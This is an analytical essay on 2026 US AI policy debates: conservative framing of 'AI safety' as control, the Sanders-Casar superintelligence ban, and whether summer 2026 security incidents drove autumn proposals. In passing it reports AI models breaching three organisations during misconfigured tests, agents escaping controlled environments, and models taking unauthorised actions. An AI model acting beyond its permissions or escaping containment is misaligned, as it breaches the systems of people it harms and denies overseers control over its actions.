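Some conservative commentators treated the dispute as a quarrel within one movement. The Dossier republished an article that divided "doomers" into those who want Anthropic to control AI and those who want to stop AI. It cited MIRI's proposed treaty, under which governments would gather AI chips into declared facilities and restrict some research, along with ControlAI's proposals for Britain and the 2023 pause letter. The article concluded that "AI safety" really means control and condemned Anthropic on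 the same grounds.

This is the clearest example here of an opponent using sweeping demands to discredit milder ones. The author also wrongly attributed the statement to a "shutdown faction", even though Verdon and other supporters of fast progress had signed it. A group with modest demands can't do much to prevent this kind of mislabeling.

Hot Air reached nearly the same conclusion without relying on MIRI's treaty proposal. Its writer acknowledged that Amodei does not want to stop AI development, but attacked his rules because the outside auditors would come from a network of organisations with ties to Anthropic. Without that proposal, The Dossier's article would lose its most vivid examples but could keep its complaints about Anthropic's voting structure and about limits on openly shared models. Both are opinion pieces by writers already hostile to regulation, and neither shows that a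 legislator changed a vote.

### Did the incidents move everyone?

The security incidents of summer 2026 are a simpler explanation for what happened in the autumn than any interaction between modest and sweeping demands. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

People on both sides of the debate over a ban cited events like these. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties urged their leaders in early September to speed up pending oversight bills, citing AI agents that had escaped controlled environments. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders opened its announcement of the ban with frightening news about AI companies. In the later release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation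 to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors mentioned hacking, the design of new viruses and the automation of AI research. Supporters of modest and sweeping measures were therefore reacting to much the same events, and their demands would have grown at the same time even if neither group had heard of the other.

Stated reasons are imperfect evidence. A moderate House member would gain nothing by admitting that Sanders had made her bill look reasonable, and she might not know it herself. But the dates also favour the incidents as the explanation. The first modest proposals of September came before or alongside the ban, so there was little time for a contrast with it to produce them. The public had been hearing calls for a pause since 2023, which makes it harder to explain why those calls would have started to work only in the autumn of 2026.

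The incidents don't explain everything. They happened after the Illinois vote and after Trump signed an order in June setting up a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release. They also didn't change Trump's opposition to binding rules. And alarm alone doesn't determine what legislators propose. They could have asked for voluntary guidelines, as Gottheimer and Lawler did, or for a licensing agency.

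If sweeping demands had an influence, they more likely affected how strict the modest proposals were. Amodei could describe government power to block training, and a wait of up to 90 days between models, as an alternative to stopping. In 2024, when Congress had no bill to ban superintelligence, a company that proposed such powers would have been at the strict end of the debate. But Amodei had spent the autumn watching his company's models do things it had not authorised, and he might have written the same essay even if Sanders had not been involved.
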